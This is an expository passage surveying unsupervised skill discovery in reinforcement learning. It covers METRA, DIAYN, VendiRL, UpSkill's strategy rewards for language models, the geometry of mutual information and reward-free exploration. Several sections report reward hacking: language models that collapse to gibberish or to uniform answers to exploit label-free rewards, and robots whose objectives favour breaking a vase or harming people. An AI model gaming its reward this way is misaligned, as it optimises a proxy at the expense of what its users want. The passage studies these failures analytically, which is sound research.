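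### Rewarding distance instead of difference

Another response is to reward skills for ending up far apart. In 2022, Seohong Park and four co-authors published Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), after finding that skills based on mutual information tended to be simple and static. LSD rewards an agent for moving as far as possible in a direction that depends on the skill. It measures distance in a straight line between the lists of numbers that describe two states.

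Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) report in *METRA* that LSD learns to move simulated robots around when it receives their positions and joint angles, but fails when it receives camera images. Straight-line distance between images is often meaningless. For example, when a small robot moves left in front of a plain wall, about as many pixels change if it moves one metre as if it moves ten. Even with positions and angles, the distance depends on units, because switching from metres to centimetres makes every change of position count a hundred times as much.

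METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Renaming the states or replacing a list of coordinates with a picture doesn't change this number. Unlike mutual information, temporal distance still distinguishes a millimetre from a kilometre, because a kilometre takes more steps to cross.

The derivation starts from the fact that mutual information measures the gap between two distributions. One is p(s,z), the real pattern of skills and states. The other is p(s)p(z), the pattern there would be if the skill had no influence on the state. Park and colleagues measure the same gap with the Wasserstein distance:

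$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z) = \mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)p(z)\big)$$

If two distributions are pictured as heaps of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. Mutual information depends only on how much sand is in each place, not on how far apart the places are.

Nobody can compute this directly for a robot, but a standard theorem gives an equivalent form:

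$$\max_{f}\;\Big(\text{average of } f \text{ over real pairs} \;-\; \text{average of } f \text{ over random pairs}\Big)$$

The function *f* scores pairs, each made up of a state and a skill. It should give high scores to states and skills that belong together and low scores to random pairings. The theorem also requires that the scores of any two pairs differ by no more than the distance between those pairs. Otherwise, *f* could exaggerate any small difference without limit.

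Park and colleagues then simplify. They make the skill *z* a direction, and they train a neural network φ, the state encoder, to give each state a position on a map with few dimensions. The score becomes the product φ(s)·z, which is large when the state lies far out in the skill's direction. They count only the last state of an episode, and they rewrite its position as the sum of all the moves that led there. This gives the final objective:

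$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)\cdot z\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le 1$$

for every pair of states one step apart. The agent's pseudo-reward at each step is

$$r = \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

For example, suppose the skill is the direction (1, 0). A step that moves the agent by (0.8, 0.6) on the map earns 0.8. A step at right angles to the skill earns nothing, and a step backwards earns a negative amount.

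The constraint limits each step to at most one unit on the map, so if the agent needs *k* steps to get from one state to another, the two are at most *k* units apart on the map. An agent with a skill of length 1 can therefore earn a large total reward only by reaching a state many steps away. A pose that takes ten steps to adopt earns at most 10, however distinctive it is, and holding it earns nothing more, while running for 200 steps can earn up to 200. DIAYN, by contrast, rewards the agent again at every step for holding the same recognisable pose.

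METRA's pseudo-reward also doesn't reward the kind of loop that the CoastRunners boat got stuck in. For a fixed encoder and skill, and ignoring discounting, the pseudo-reward is potential-based, so an agent that returns to its starting state earns a total of zero.

Training alternates between the encoder and the policy. The encoder learns to stretch the map along the directions in which the skills travel, with a penalty for stretching any single step beyond one unit. The algorithm adjusts the size of this penalty during training. The policy then learns to maximize the pseudo-reward using soft actor-critic, as in DIAYN.

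A map with few dimensions can't show everything. Park and colleagues prove that a simplified version of METRA keeps the directions in which states are most spread out in time. This is the temporal counterpart of principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. For a robot on an open floor, those directions usually correspond to its horizontal position, because crossing the floor takes far longer than bending a leg.

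### What agents learned with METRA

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments. The half-cheetah received 18 numbers describing its body, and the ant received 29. A four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, generally using eight random seeds for each.

For the walking robots, coverage was the number of one-unit squares of floor the robot entered across 48 randomly chosen skills (or one-unit intervals, for the half-cheetah). METRA did best in most environments. It was the only method that learned from images to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around in varied ways. DIAYN's skills covered little ground, and so did those of CIC, which adds an exploration bonus to mutual information.

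Methods that only explore also struggled, even with the ant's 29 numbers. A robot can move its joints into almost endless new combinations of angles without going anywhere.

When a second policy learned to choose among METRA's skills to earn a task reward, METRA had the best or nearly the best results on five tasks, such as jumping hurdles and reaching distant points. METRA can also move toward a goal state *g* without further training, by choosing the skill that points from φ(s) to φ(g). On five goal-reaching tasks, it outperformed LEXA, a leading method that explores and learns to reach goals at the same time.

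These are strong results, but counting squares of floor is not a neutral test. It measures travel, which METRA favours because travel takes many steps. An agent with a hundred different gestures would score almost nothing if it stayed where it was. The kitchen is a more independent test, because Park and colleagues counted how many of six preset tasks, involving objects such as the kettle and the microwave, the robot happened to complete. Methods that only explore also did reasonably well there.

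Temporal distance can also understate irreversible changes. A robot may need one step to knock a vase off a table, but no number of steps will put the vase back together. Distances on METRA's map are the same in both directions, so the constraint uses the smaller of the two step counts. The states before and after the fall are therefore at most one unit apart, like the positions before and after an ordinary footstep. Park and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest a distance that can differ by direction. They write that the problem matters little in their environments because most movements there work about equally well both ways.

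### Where people still decide

METRA relies on fewer hints than its predecessors. Park and colleagues did not restrict the encoder to the robot's position or end episodes early. Designers still make several decisions that shape what an agent learns from METRA or DIAYN.

The designer influences which skills the agent learns by choosing what information the objective uses. Renaming states leaves the mutual information between skills and states unchanged, but hiding part of the state can change it. When DIAYN's discriminator receives only the ant's centre of mass, it cannot distinguish two poses in the same place, so the ant has to travel to make its skills distinguishable. Eysenbach and colleagues call the resulting improvement in navigation unsurprising, since they had added supervision.

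Klemsdal and colleagues object that choosing features by hand defeats the purpose of unsupervised learning. They trained a network to distinguish states that an expert visits from states that a random policy visits, and used what it learned to compress the state to three or five numbers. The robots' skills then covered a wider range of distances. But in their simplest test, where a point moves inside a square, the expert was an agent trained on a hand-written reward, so the features depended on that reward even though the network never received it.

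The designer must choose how many skills the agent learns. Lintunen notes that if there are too few, the agent may find a distinguishable region for each one and then move about aimlessly within it. If there are too many, training takes a lot of computation. In METRA, the number and type of skills also determine how much the map can represent, so the designer decides how much room there is for anything besides travel. Park and colleagues gave the ant and the humanoid two-dimensional skills, and both maps came to represent horizontal position. With 16 separate skills, the half-cheetah also learned to do a backflip and hold a still posture.

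The designer still has to choose what counts as far. Park and colleagues say that the distance measure determines "the priority by which the behaviors are learned". Temporal distance requires less judgement than a hand-made formula, but it gives priority to whatever takes longest to reach.

The designer chooses when an episode ends, and this choice affects the agent's total reward. DIAYN's −log p(z) term rewards the agent for keeping the episode going. With 50 skills, a perfectly recognisable agent receives about 3.9 per step. If it falls at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode and the episode ends, it misses out on about 3,500 in total, ignoring discounting.

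Eysenbach and colleagues justify the term by imagining that episodes never end and that every skill eventually reaches the same dead state, such as one in which all the sensors have broken. From then on, the discriminator would do no better than chance at identifying the skill. Including the term in a finite episode has the same effect as penalising the agent for that endless period. This is a reasonable way to treat a robot's fall, but the designer is still deciding how bad a fall is.

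The designer chooses the environment in which the agent practises. For the ant's navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues reduced the gear ratio of every joint to make learning more stable. For the robots that learned from images, Park and colleagues coloured the floor in a gradient so that the agent could work out its location. Without such a cue, the images might look much the same wherever the robot stood, and little would lead METRA to favour skills that move the robot around. The colouring therefore helps determine which skills the agent learns, even though it isn't a reward.

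None of these choices specifies where the agent should go, and one set can serve many later tasks, so making them may well be easier than specifying a reward for each task. Mistakes may be harder to notice, though, because a designer who asked only for diverse skills has no particular behaviour to compare the result with. If the goal were for a boat to finish a race, the designer could see that it was circling instead.

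### Diversity depends on the measure

VendiRL makes the designer's choice explicit. The user supplies a function that compares two skills and returns their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. Lintunen puts the results for all *n* skills into a table **K** and calculates the Vendi Score, a measure that Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng adapted from ecology:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

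The λs are the eigenvalues of **K**/n, which describe how the similarities are distributed. The score can be read as the effective number of different skills. For two skills with similarity *k*, the eigenvalues are (1+k)/2 and (1−k)/2, so the score is 1 if the skills are identical (*k* = 1), about 1.75 if *k* = 0.5, and 2 if they are completely different (*k* = 0).

Lintunen tried three similarity functions. The first compares the directions of the skills' average positions, the second measures the distance between those positions, and the third compares how widely the agent roams when using each skill. The table applies them to three invented pairs of skills.

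| Pair of skills | By direction | By distance | By spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stays 1 m east of the start, the other 10 m east | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| One stays 1 m east, the other 1 m north | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| Both average 1 m east, but one stands still and the other roams several metres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Each pair counts as one skill by at least one measure and as about two by another. No calculation can settle which measure is right. Distance and direction matter for delivering parcels, but spread may matter more for searching a field.

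VendiRL also uses the score as the agent's reward. Lintunen trained agents with eight skills in a small square world, once with each function. Comparing directions produced skills that moved off at different angles, comparing distances produced skills that moved away from one another, and comparing spread produced skills that covered areas of different sizes. This was a proof of concept in two dimensions, and Lintunen did not test whether the skills help with later tasks. Still, the same algorithm learned three different sets of skills from three definitions of "diverse", which is clear evidence that the word alone is an incomplete instruction.

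### Language models without an answer key

Training a language model to solve problems usually requires an answer key or some other way to check its work. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also trained models on signals that need no key, such as a model's confidence in its own answer or the majority vote among several of its answers. A model can exploit these signals by always giving the same answer to a question, because its answers then agree perfectly whether or not they are right.

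Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time. The majority of its sampled answers will usually be "yes", so rewarding agreement with the majority pushes the model towards always saying "yes". Its accuracy on the question then rises from 70% to 100% if "yes" is correct and falls from 30% to 0 if it isn't, but the reward increases equally in both cases.

Whether this works therefore depends on how often the majority is right. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 school-level maths problems. Before further training, single answers from Qwen 2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, were right 53.4% of the time. The most common of five answers was right for 61.0% of the problems. The vote is a better training signal than a single answer, but it would have been wrong or tied on the other 39% of problems.

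UpSkill itself tries to make answers differ. Shah and colleagues put a strategy number from 1 to 5 in front of each question, which plays the role of the skill *z*. For a response made up of the tokens (pieces of text) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the model receives the pseudo-reward

$$r = \sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the question. Like the pseudo-reward in DADS, it is high when the chosen strategy makes the output more likely than the other strategies do on average. Shah and colleagues normally add this to a reward for correct answers. The hope is that if one strategy fails on a problem, another will succeed. They also trained models on the pseudo-reward alone, with no answer key.

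The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of five answers was correct, with the accuracy of single answers in brackets. R1-1.5B is a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and pseudo-reward | Pseudo-reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.0 (53.4) | 89.8 (58.5) | 93.0 (64.7) | 91.2 (61.6) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.4 (77.0) | 93.2 (84.2) | 94.0 (78.0) | 91.2 (75.2) |
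| R1-1.5B | 70.4 (31.2) | 75.6 (36.2) | 60.6 (20.4) | 62.0 (21.8) |

The pseudo-reward improved Qwen on every measure here, and it helped even without an answer key. For Llama, adding it to the correctness reward gained only 0.8 percentage points over correctness alone, or four problems out of 500, and single answers became less accurate. R1-1.5B got worse. Shah and colleagues did not evaluate runs in which training had clearly collapsed, so these figures come from the better runs.

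Those collapses in language models resemble the frozen cheetah. A common cause was that the model learned to produce a different kind of "gibberish" for each strategy, which made the strategies easy to tell apart but the answers wrong. When Shah and colleagues trained without an answer key, they had to use a version saved before the collapse, after 200 training steps for Llama and 800 for Qwen. Identifying that point requires either a person's judgement or a test.

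The formula may encourage the problem. With five equally likely strategies, the mutual information per response can be at most log 5, or about 1.61. Yet the average pseudo-reward in Shah and colleagues' most successful Qwen runs reached 8.05, probably because the formula gives all five strategies equal weight at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which one is in use. The model can therefore earn credit repeatedly for identifying the same strategy.

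Shah and colleagues observed that even in healthy runs, the strategies often differed in formatting or wording rather than in their approach to the problem. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one strategy, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. Translating a solution is similar to the renaming of states described earlier, because it makes the strategy easy to identify but can leave the reasoning unchanged. A version of the reward that compared meanings instead of tokens was unstable.

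A penalty for straying from the original model helped most against collapse. With the penalty and no answer key, Qwen got at least one of five answers right on 90.0% of problems, Llama on 92.8% and R1-1.5B on 71.2%, all higher than before training. The penalty needs no labels, but it still depends on human judgement because it keeps the model close to what it had already learned, largely from text that people wrote.

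## Can one set of skills serve every later task?

If one set of skills could serve every later task, a designer would need to make these choices only once. When Eysenbach and colleagues introduced DIAYN, they wrote that its skills "can be used for many different tasks" because the agent learns them before it knows the task. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) later proved that skills chosen to maximise mutual information generally leave out the best behaviour for many tasks. They also proved that the average of the skills is, in one particular sense, the best starting point for learning an unknown task.

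### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The argument is geometric. In an environment with three states, a policy's state occupancy is a list of three numbers that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state. The environment usually makes some points in the triangle impossible to reach. An agent that starts in the hall, for example, can't spend all its time in the kitchen.

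The points the agent can reach form a shape without holes or dents. Given any two policies, the agent can toss a coin at the start of each episode to decide which one to follow, and its occupancy is then halfway between theirs. Changing the coin's bias gives the other points on the line between them. A single ordinary policy can always produce the same occupancy without the initial coin toss. In each state, it mixes the two policies' actions according to how much time each of them spends there.

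The reachable set is therefore a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, like a cut gemstone. Each corner corresponds to at least one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

A reward function is a direction in the same picture. A policy's average reward is the sum of occupancy times reward, so it rises at a constant rate as the policy's point moves in that direction. An optimal policy is one whose point lies furthest that way. If you slide a ruler across a polygon, the last thing it touches is either a corner or a whole side with a corner at each end. So every reward that depends only on the state has an optimal policy at a corner. Every corner is also optimal for some reward.

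A set of skills would need one skill for each corner to contain an optimal policy for every such reward. Eysenbach and colleagues call finding the smallest such set the vertex discovery problem.

### Where mutual information puts the skills

Mutual information has a simple meaning in this picture. It is the average divergence between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills:

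$$I(S;Z) = \sum_z p(z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)$$

The analysis covers only this quantity, without DIAYN's bonus for random actions, and it lets the algorithm set how often to draw each skill.

The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners. If one didn't, its occupancy would be a mixture of several corners, and the agent could replace that skill with separate skills at those corners, drawn in the same proportions. The average occupancy would stay the same, but observing a state would give more information about which skill was running, so the mutual information would rise. So every skill learned this way is optimal for some task.

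The skills must also all be equally far from the average occupancy, measured by the divergence. If one skill were further away than another, the agent could raise the mutual information by drawing the further one more often. The chosen skills therefore lie on something like a circle centred on the average occupancy.

This limits how many distinct skills there can be. In a flat plane, three points determine a circle, and a fourth point lies on it only by coincidence. Similarly, with |S| states, the centre has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because its entries must add up to 1, and the radius adds one more unknown. Each skill supplies one equation, so |S| skills determine the centre and radius. Unless extra corners happen to lie on the same circle, the agent learns at most |S| distinct skills, and asking for more produces duplicates.

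The polytope can have far more corners than that. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and in some environments each one is a separate corner. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) corners but at most ten distinct skills. Rewarding the agent for skills that differ in their actions as well as their states doesn't solve the problem. In one example, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the skills covered three of the six corners with or without this change.

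However, the number of missing corners doesn't show how much reward the agent would lose. The reward at two neighbouring corners may be almost the same under most reward functions, and many environments have far fewer corners than the maximum.

### Three rooms, two skills

An agent may learn even fewer than |S| skills. Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state environment in which maximizing mutual information produces only two skills. The invented numerical example below works the same way.

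An agent starts in the middle of three rooms, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. It can step into the left room or the right room, and once there it can't leave. It can also try to wait in the middle, but the floor is slippery. At each step there is a 50% chance that it slides out, to either side with equal probability. The first step counts for 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 of the discounted time, so an agent that goes straight to the left room spends 0.2 of its time in the middle and 0.8 on the left. If it waits, the middle room's share is

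$$0.2\,\big(1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{0.2}{1-0.4} = \frac13$$

and the two side rooms split the rest equally. These three policies are the corners of the polytope.

If the agent draws "go left" and "go right" equally often, the average occupancy of the two policies is 0.4 on the left, 0.2 in the middle and 0.4 on the right. The last column of the table shows how far each policy is from that average.

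| Policy | Left | Middle | Right | Divergence from the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wait | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The mutual information of the two skills is 0.8 bits. Waiting lies well inside their circle, so adding it would reduce the mutual information, to about 0.55 bits if the agent drew all three policies equally often. An agent with 50 skill codes could therefore maximize mutual information by going left with 25 of them and right with the other 25.

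Suppose someone wants the agent to stay in the middle room and gives it a reward of 1 for each step there. Waiting would earn an average of 0.33 per step, but either skill earns only 0.2. A second policy that switches between the skills can't improve on that, because both leave the middle room immediately. Waiting scores poorly on mutual information because an observer would often mistake it for one of the other skills, but this has no bearing on whether anyone will want the agent to wait.

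### Why the average is a good starting point

The positive theorem concerns an agent that goes on learning after it receives a reward. It starts with some occupancy ρ. An adversary then picks the reward function that will cause the most trouble, and the agent moves to a new occupancy ρ*. The agent pays for any reward it still misses, called its regret, and for how far it had to move. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

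$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\;\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\text{regret}(\rho^*, r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

and that the best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

To see why, let ρ⁺ be the best occupancy for the adversary's reward. The agent can always move all the way there, which leaves no regret and costs the divergence between ρ⁺ and ρ. It never has to pay more than that. But for any ρ⁺, the adversary can choose the reward

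$$r(s) = \log\rho^+(s) - \log\rho(s)$$

which leaves the agent no cheaper option. The worst case is therefore the divergence to the furthest corner, and the best starting point is the one that makes this as small as possible. That point is the centre of the circle. Maximising mutual information spreads the skills apart, but in doing so it puts their average within reach of everything.

In the three-room example, an agent that starts from the average faces a penalty of at most 0.8 bits. If it starts by waiting, the penalty could be 0.86 bits if the adversary rewards either side room. If it starts from "go left", the penalty has no upper limit, because that skill never visits the right room.

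How reassuring this result is depends on how the agent adapts. The theorem assumes that the agent can change its occupancy directly. A real agent has to change the parameters of a neural network and find out by trial and error how this affects which states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their version of adaptation as a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm. It ignores how the agent collects data, estimates its occupancy and updates its policy.

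In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out another mismatch with practice. Researchers usually start from one of the skills, not from their average. The DIAYN experiments, for example, continued training from the best-scoring skill. The distance from the target to the nearest skill is then what matters, and maximising mutual information doesn't guarantee that it will be small. When more than |S| corners lie on the circle, several sets of skills can have the same maximal mutual information, and some of those sets contain two nearly identical skills. Yang and colleagues propose also measuring how easy it is to recognise the least recognisable skill. They prove that, under certain assumptions, raising this number can reduce the worst-case distance.

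Practicing skills might also give the agent a useful description of its surroundings, even if the skills themselves don't prove useful. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) studies Contrastive Successor Features, a method whose pseudo-reward has the same form as METRA's. The paper proves that the method's encoder can recover the environment's true underlying features, such as a robot's position, up to a linear transformation, even from camera images. The proof needs strong assumptions, for instance that all changes of state have the same length and cluster around the skill's direction in a particular way. Tests in simulators supported the result. An agent with such features would still have to learn how to use them for a task, but it wouldn't have to learn to extract them from images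 at the same time.

### Finding the missing corners

In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds every corner. Yang and colleagues found a procedure that does so in principle. It learns one skill at a time, and each new skill must lie as far as possible from every mixture of the skills already found. They measure how far apart skills are with the Wasserstein distance, which METRA's derivation also uses. In the three-room example, an agent that already has "go left" and "go right" would learn to wait next. If neighbouring rooms are one unit apart, waiting is about 0.13 units from the nearest mixture of the other two skills.

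The procedure takes one round for each corner, which could be more than a million for ten states and four actions. Someone also has to define the distance between any two states, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may require strong prior knowledge.

A less ambitious aim is to cover only the tasks that a designer can describe with a short list of features. For a simulated car, these might include its speed and whether it is in the right-hand lane. Each task is then a set of weights **w**, with the reward

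$$r_{\mathbf w}(s,a,s') = \boldsymbol\phi(s,a,s')\cdot\mathbf w$$

Even this can require many policies, because the number often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, reduce the number by adding a second policy that can change the weights from one state to the next. A driver who wants to go fast and keep right might weight only speed while the right-hand lane is full, then switch to changing lanes. They prove that a set of base policies no larger than the usual one, and possibly much smaller, is enough to solve every task of this form. In a simulated mining task with three features, two or three base policies came close to the best possible results.

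This does save work, but the method is no longer reward-free. The designer supplies the features, and the agent learns its base policies from rewards built from them. If the features don't include flower beds, no choice of weights can protect them.

### What counts as reaching a goal?

Many researchers judge skills by whether they help an agent reach a given state. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) show in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* that the field uses at least three definitions of even this seemingly simple task, and that these definitions can conflict.

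- With a persistent goal, the agent earns a reward at every step it spends at the goal, and later rewards count for less.
- With exact timing, it must be at the goal after exactly *K* steps.
- With an opportunity window, it must reach the goal at some point within *K* steps, and may earn more for arriving early.

They illustrate the conflict with an agent that has to cross a river. It can walk to a bridge, which is slow but safe, or try to jump, which is quick but usually fails. Suppose the bridge route takes three steps. A jump succeeds 8% of the time from the starting point and 10% from one step further along. An agent that misses is stuck in the river, and one that gets across stays at the goal. With *K* = 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, the three plans score as follows.

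| Definition | Jump at once | Take a step, then jump | Use the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.25** |
| Exact timing | 0.08 | **0.10** | 0 |
| Opportunity window | **0.08** | 0.05 | 0 |

Each definition has a different best plan. The bridge is too slow for either deadline. With exact timing, the agent gains nothing by arriving early, so it takes the extra step to improve its chances. With the opportunity window, the slightly better odds aren't worth the delay.

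Modirshanechi and colleagues then ask which kind of skill prepares an agent for which kind of goal. They start by measuring goal sensitivity, which is how much better an agent does at a goal when that goal is the one it has been told to pursue than when it has been told to pursue a random one. For persistent goals and exact timing, the agent's average score is

$$J = C + \frac1N$$

where *C* is the goal sensitivity and *N* is the number of states. An agent that ignored its instructions would score 1/N.

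When an agent responds strongly to its goal, the goal is easy to guess from the outcome. For persistent goals and exact timing, the mutual information between goal and outcome lies between two limits that both rise with goal sensitivity. If the agent pursues each goal by running a skill assigned to that goal, and the skills are used about equally often across the goals, this mutual information is close to the quantity that skill discovery maximises.

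The right "outcome" depends on the definition. For a persistent goal, it is the state at a randomly chosen moment, with earlier moments more likely. The distribution of that state is the occupancy that the polytope describes. For exact timing, the outcome is the state at step *K*. VIC similarly identifies an option by the state in which it ends. For an opportunity window, Modirshanechi and colleagues propose a new outcome, a list of how soon the agent first reached each state. With this outcome, high goal sensitivity implies high mutual information in general, but the reverse may not hold.

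Practice can be useless for a later task if the objective used to learn the skills doesn't match that task. Suppose an agent learns skills that follow different routes to the same place. An observer who sees the whole route can identify the skill perfectly, so an objective based on routes reaches its maximum. But if the task is to be at a chosen place at step *K*, all the skills are equivalent.

The definitions often agree, though. When actions always have the same effect, as in some standard benchmarks, the shortest path is best for both persistent goals and opportunity windows. If the agent can also wait anywhere, it can satisfy exact timing by arriving early and staying put. The choice of definition is therefore most likely to cause trouble where actions can fail, as they do for physical robots. Even for a request as plain as "go there", the designer must decide how to weigh speed against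 reliability before the agent starts to practise.

### Collecting data instead of skills

An agent could also prepare for unknown tasks by learning how its environment works and leaving the choice of behaviour until later. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that explores for a number of episodes without any reward and then loses access to the environment. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the agent has to work out a good policy from the data it has collected. Their algorithm has four steps:

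1. For each state and each time step, learn policies that are likely to be in that state at that time, by using a temporary reward of 1 for being there and 0 otherwise.
2. Run these policies in random order and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate the probability of each next state, given the current state, action and time step.
4. When a reward arrives, calculate the best policy for the estimated environment.

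The temporary rewards resemble skill discovery because they also produce a collection of policies that reach different states. An agent that can only choose from such a collection will lack the best policy for some later tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues give a three-state example in which policies that each aim at a single state and action are all suboptimal for a reward that covers two of the states. Jin and colleagues don't need the policies to be good at later tasks, because they use them only to collect data.

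For *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, they prove that the agent needs at most about

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. With high probability, the agent can then find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible, for any number of reward functions that give between 0 and 1 per step. They also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. Learning from a single reward that is known in advance takes about H²SA/ε². Being ready for every reward therefore costs at least *S* times as much, or 100 times as much in an environment with 100 states.

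The extra factor arises because an agent preparing for a single reward has less to learn. It only needs to know the average value of the next state, while an agent preparing for any reward has to know how likely each possible next state is. However, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that this gap disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transitions are both linear functions of known features.

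The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach because, with rewards between 0 and 1, they contribute little to the total. If one outcome is a thousand times worse than any other, the designer has to shrink all the other rewards to fit that range. To keep the same precision about ordinary outcomes, ε must then be a thousand times smaller, which makes the main term of the bound a million times larger.

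The approach helps people who struggle to write rewards. Jin and colleagues note that designers often adjust a reward by trial and error, and *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives the same reason for studying the problem. With a good dataset, a designer can try a reward, look at the policy it produces and try another, without having the agent explore again. But the agent will plan just as competently for a mistaken reward as for a correct one. Outside a simulator, exploration is also risky, because the algorithm deliberately learns to reach every state it can reach with reasonable probability, including any in which it breaks something.

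### Tasks outside these guarantees

All these results restrict what a task can be. In the polytope analysis, the reward depends only on the state, though a designer can include the previous action in the state if it matters. Jin and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the time step. Neither analysis covers a reward that depends on what happened earlier, unless the state includes a record of it.

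A security robot, for example, might have to check two rooms on every shift. One policy spends half of each shift in each room. Another picks a room at random and stays there until the shift ends, so it never checks both rooms in one shift. Over many shifts, and ignoring discounting, the two policies have the same occupancy, so they earn the same under every reward that depends only on the state.

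The usual remedy is to add a memory to the state, such as a record of which rooms the robot has checked. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024 and multiply the S² in the exploration bound by about a million. The exploration actually needed may grow much less, because a robot that knows how its movements take it from room to room can also predict which rooms it will have checked. A fixed set of skills is less flexible. If the objective didn't include the memory during practice, the agent had no incentive to learn a skill that visits both rooms.

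Sometimes the state already contains the record the agent needs. Alegre and colleagues tested an agent on a grid where it had to collect every item of one type before touching any of another. No fixed weighting of the two types expresses this rule, but the agent could choose new weights in each state, so it learned to follow the rule by switching between its base policies.

Other tasks concern how an agent divides its time. In the three-room example, someone might want the agent to split its time equally between the left and right rooms. This behaviour is a point in the middle of one side of the polytope. No reward based on the state can make it the only optimal behaviour, because any such reward that makes it optimal also makes always going left optimal.

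The guarantees also assume that the later task takes place in the environment where the agent practiced. If the environment changes, the polytope changes too, and the agent's data may no longer apply. Alice's robot could have explored dirt and grass thoroughly and planned perfectly for any reward she wrote, but its data would still have included nothing about lava.

Finally, the counts of skills and episodes apply to environments with a finite number of states. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so |S| is infinite and a limit of |S| skills doesn't restrict their number. Designers can divide the angles into small ranges, but 12 joints with only ten ranges each have a trillion combinations. Behavioural foundation models, which return a policy as soon as they receive a reward, use neural networks to generalise across states instead of enumerating them.

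## What do such skills miss about what people want, and can guidance supply it?

An agent could have a skill for every possible task without learning which of them people want done. Skill-discovery objectives measure how easily an observer could tell skills apart, or how many steps separate the states the skills reach. Neither quantity depends on whether an outcome is harmful, so an agent that maximises either one has no reason to treat harm and benefit differently.

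### A room with a vase

If a robot can finish an episode on the left or right of a room, and nothing else in the room can change, an observer can distinguish two outcomes. The mutual information between skill and outcome is then at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the room also has a vase that the robot can knock over, the robot can finish on either side with the vase whole or broken. These four outcomes raise the maximum to ln 4, or about 1.39.

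Suppose the robot has four equally likely skills and maximises DIAYN's pseudo-reward. If no skill breaks the vase, two skills must share each side of the room. The discriminator can give the right skill a probability of only 0.5, so the robot earns ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = 0.69 per step. If one skill on each side breaks the vase, the discriminator can identify all four, and the robot earns ln 1 − ln 0.25 = 1.39 per step. If we ignore the few steps it takes to reach each outcome, the robot doubles its pseudo-reward by learning to break the vase.

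The robot would gain just as much by learning to mend a vase that started in pieces. Mutual information rewards control over the vase, and as the relabelling argument showed, the score stays the same if we swap "whole" and "broken". A designer could remove the reward for breaking the vase by hiding it from the discriminator. But there would still be no penalty for breaking it, so the robot may knock it over while crossing the room.

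METRA rewards distance measured in steps. Breaking a vase takes only one step, so the robot has little reason to break one for its own sake, but it also has no reason to go around one. If a detour takes four extra steps, a robot that avoids the vase may finish up to four units short of where it could have been, and lose that much pseudo-reward.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give the example of a cooking robot that practises different ways to use a kitchen knife and learns to injure someone. They explain that an agent without context treats every aspect of its environment as equally relevant.

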